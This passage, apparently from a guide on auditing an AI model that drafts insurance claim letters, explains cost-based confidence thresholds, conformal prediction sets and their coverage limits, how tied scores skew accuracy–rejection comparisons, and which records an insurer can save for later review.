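| Send if the score is 0.9 or more | 50% | 94% | £40,000 |
| Review everything | 0% | – | £50,000 |

The threshold depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs £300, the threshold falls to 0.76, and the insurer would also send letters with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. If an error costs £10,000, it rises to 0.954, and every claim in the sample needs a review. Payment and refusal letters need separate values of *L*, because a wrong payment costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a householder without a ceiling. No confidence method can determine how much weight to give that harm.

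The formula treats reviewers as equally reliable on every claim. They are probably less reliable on the hard claims that a threshold sends them, and a reviewer who reads the assistant's letter first may repeat its mistakes. The financial-documents paper lists such correlated errors, along with delays and differences in skill, as factors a real model may have to include.

The insurer should test the chosen rule on claims that weren't used to choose it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) chooses the cut-off on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, answering everything gives an average loss of 0.306 per item. Recalibrating the scores before applying one cut-off reduced the loss by up to 0.028 more than applying one cut-off to the original scores. Keeping the original scores but giving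 each group of cases its own cut-off reduced it just as much. An insurer with separate figures for storm, theft and flood claims could therefore use whichever method is easier to maintain.

It should also check coverage and accuracy at several thresholds, because a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate among the letters sent. Suppose 100 claims have an answer share of 1 and 85 of those decisions are right, while another 100 have a share of 0.9 and 95 are right. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1 would lower accuracy from 90% to 85%. This could happen if the old-roof claims, where the assistant always makes the same mistake, all have a share of 1.

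Even in the table above, the top group's 235 right decisions out of 250 give a 95% interval of 0.90 to 0.96, whose lower end only just clears the threshold. Once the rule is running, nobody checks the high-scoring letters any more, so the insurer will stop learning how often those are wrong unless it keeps sending a random few for review.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of a probability, conformal prediction produces a list of decisions for each claim. It sets the cut-off for the list so that the right decision is on it at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, propose sampling frequencies as a substitute for token probabilities. With answer shares from ten reruns per claim, the procedure is:

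1. For each of *n* checked claims, compute the score $s_i = 1-\hat p_i$, where $\hat p_i$ is the share of reruns that reached the *right* decision.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With $\alpha$ as the tolerated rate of missing the right decision, take the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new claim, list every decision with a share of at least $1-\hat q$.

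Suppose there are 20 checked claims and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The position is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The scores might be:

| Score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 19th score is 0.7, so the list contains every decision with a share of at least 0.3. If ten reruns of the ceiling claim produce "pay" seven times, "refuse" twice and "refer" once, the list contains only "pay". If they produce "pay" five times, "refuse" four times and "refer" once, the list contains "pay" and "refuse", and the insurer could send the claim to a person.

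The guarantee assumes that the new claim comes from the same source as the 20 checked ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 21 places in the combined order, so it has a 19/21 chance, or 90.5%, of being among the lowest 19. Rounding down to the 18th score would give 85.7% and miss the target. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the shares are uncalibrated or uninformative, because poor scores produce longer lists.

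Yang and Liu tested six open models of up to 13 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. For eight subjects, they randomly split the questions in half 100 times, and the average rate of missing the right answer stayed within the chosen limit. Entropy computed from the samples predicted errors about as well as entropy from token probabilities, with average AUROCs of 0.673 and 0.661 on MMLU. The models answered with a single token, so these results are weak evidence about decisions that follow long reasoning.

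Repeated errors can make the lists useless to the insurer. When every rerun reaches the same wrong decision, the right one has a share of 0 and the score is 1. The assistant described earlier gets 20% of claims wrong and repeats 80% of its errors in every rerun, so at least 16% of all claims have a score of 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and plenty of checked claims, the cut-off would be 1, and the guarantee would hold only because every list contained all three decisions.

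The 90% is also an average over cases. Coverage could be 95% on 800 ordinary claims and 70% on 200 claims about old roofs, since (760 + 140)/1,000 is 90%. The 90% also may not hold for the claims the insurer would most like to automate, which are those whose list contains a single decision. If 600 of the 1,000 lists contained a single decision and all 100 misses were among them, only 83% of those decisions would be right.

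The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of cases changes. After a hard winter, half of all claims might come from old roofs, and average coverage would fall to 82.5% even if the assistant stayed the same. Yang and Liu's proof requires the checked cases and the new one to be independent draws from the same distribution, although their introduction describes conformal prediction as robust to such shifts. A new model version or a different temperature for the reruns can also violate that requirement. The insurer then needs newly checked claims to reset the cut-off.

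### Scores with many ties

With only a few reruns, the share that give a particular answer can take only a few values, so scores based on these shares alone cluster at certain values. *API Is Enough* (2024), an earlier method for conformal prediction without token probabilities, adds two finer measures to address this.

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how such ties affect comparisons between methods, using the accuracy–rejection curve. This curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects its least confident ones, and evaluators often summarize it by the area under it. They have to choose how to fill in the curve between available thresholds. Linear interpolation draws a straight line, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy of the earlier threshold until the next one.

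Suppose an assistant gets 80% of 1,000 claims right, and its few reruns are unanimous on 700 of them, of which 90% are right. If the score records only whether they were unanimous, the insurer can reject nothing, reject 300 claims or reject everything. By convention, accuracy is 100% once a system rejects everything. The two areas are:

$$\text{Stepwise: } 0.3\times0.80+0.7\times0.90=0.87$$

$$\text{Linear: } 0.3\times0.85+0.7\times0.95=0.92$$

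The extra 0.05 comes from thresholds that don't exist. Most of it lies past the point where 300 claims have been rejected. There the straight line climbs towards 100%, although the insurer has no way to choose among the unanimous claims. Another method with many distinct scores and an area of 0.89 would rank below this one under linear interpolation but above it under stepwise interpolation.

The same reversal happened with Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets:

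| Method | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Answer share from four reruns | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two candidates with confidences | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

The answer share went from first place to last. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, and the AUROC results support that recommendation, since the answer share was also the weakest of the five on that measure (0.573). Before an insurer relies on a published ranking, it should check how the evaluator treated ties and which thresholds the method offers. On SST-2, the model's stated confidence gave 97.9% accuracy if the system rejected 23.6% of answers, but the next threshold, which brought accuracy above 98%, required rejecting 39.7%. Weighting the digits by their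 token probabilities reduced that rejection rate to 28.1%.

### What to save when the decision is made

Much of the estimation in an audit is necessary only because the insurer kept nothing except the letter. It could save the following at the time:

| Record | Later use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full input, with instructions, documents in order and tool results | Faithful reruns and controlled changes | Storage, and protection of personal data |
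| Exact model version, settings, date and any seed | Showing whether a rerun tests the same system | Almost none |
| Full output, with the reasoning or its summary and token count | Checking the stated reasons | Storage |
| Rejected candidates and the rule that chose among them | Seeing alternatives that the system already produced | Storage |
| Several fresh reruns | Answer shares, and a reference sample for detecting a changed model | One model run each |
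| Results of any human check | Calibration, thresholds and conformal cut-offs | The handler's time |

Storing the claim files is cheap. A file of 20,000 tokens takes about 80 kilobytes as plain text, so 100,000 claims a year would need around 8 gigabytes. Scans and photographs need more space, but the insurer probably keeps those already. But the files contain personal details, so every additional copy needs the same access controls and deletion dates as the original.

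Reruns are the main expense. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, four predictions cost 4.0 times as much as one, and a single answer with a stated confidence cost 1.7 times as much. The second figure would probably be lower for a long letter, because the confidence adds only a few digits. Rerunning every claim five times would multiply the insurer's model costs by six, but rerunning a random tenth five times would multiply them by only 1.5. The random tenth is enough to estimate average stability over all claims, but an auditor who asks about a claim outside it will find no reruns. The insurer could therefore also rerun every claim above a certain amount.

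The reruns should start soon after the letter, before the provider changes the model, and should be recorded separately from the letter sent to the householder.
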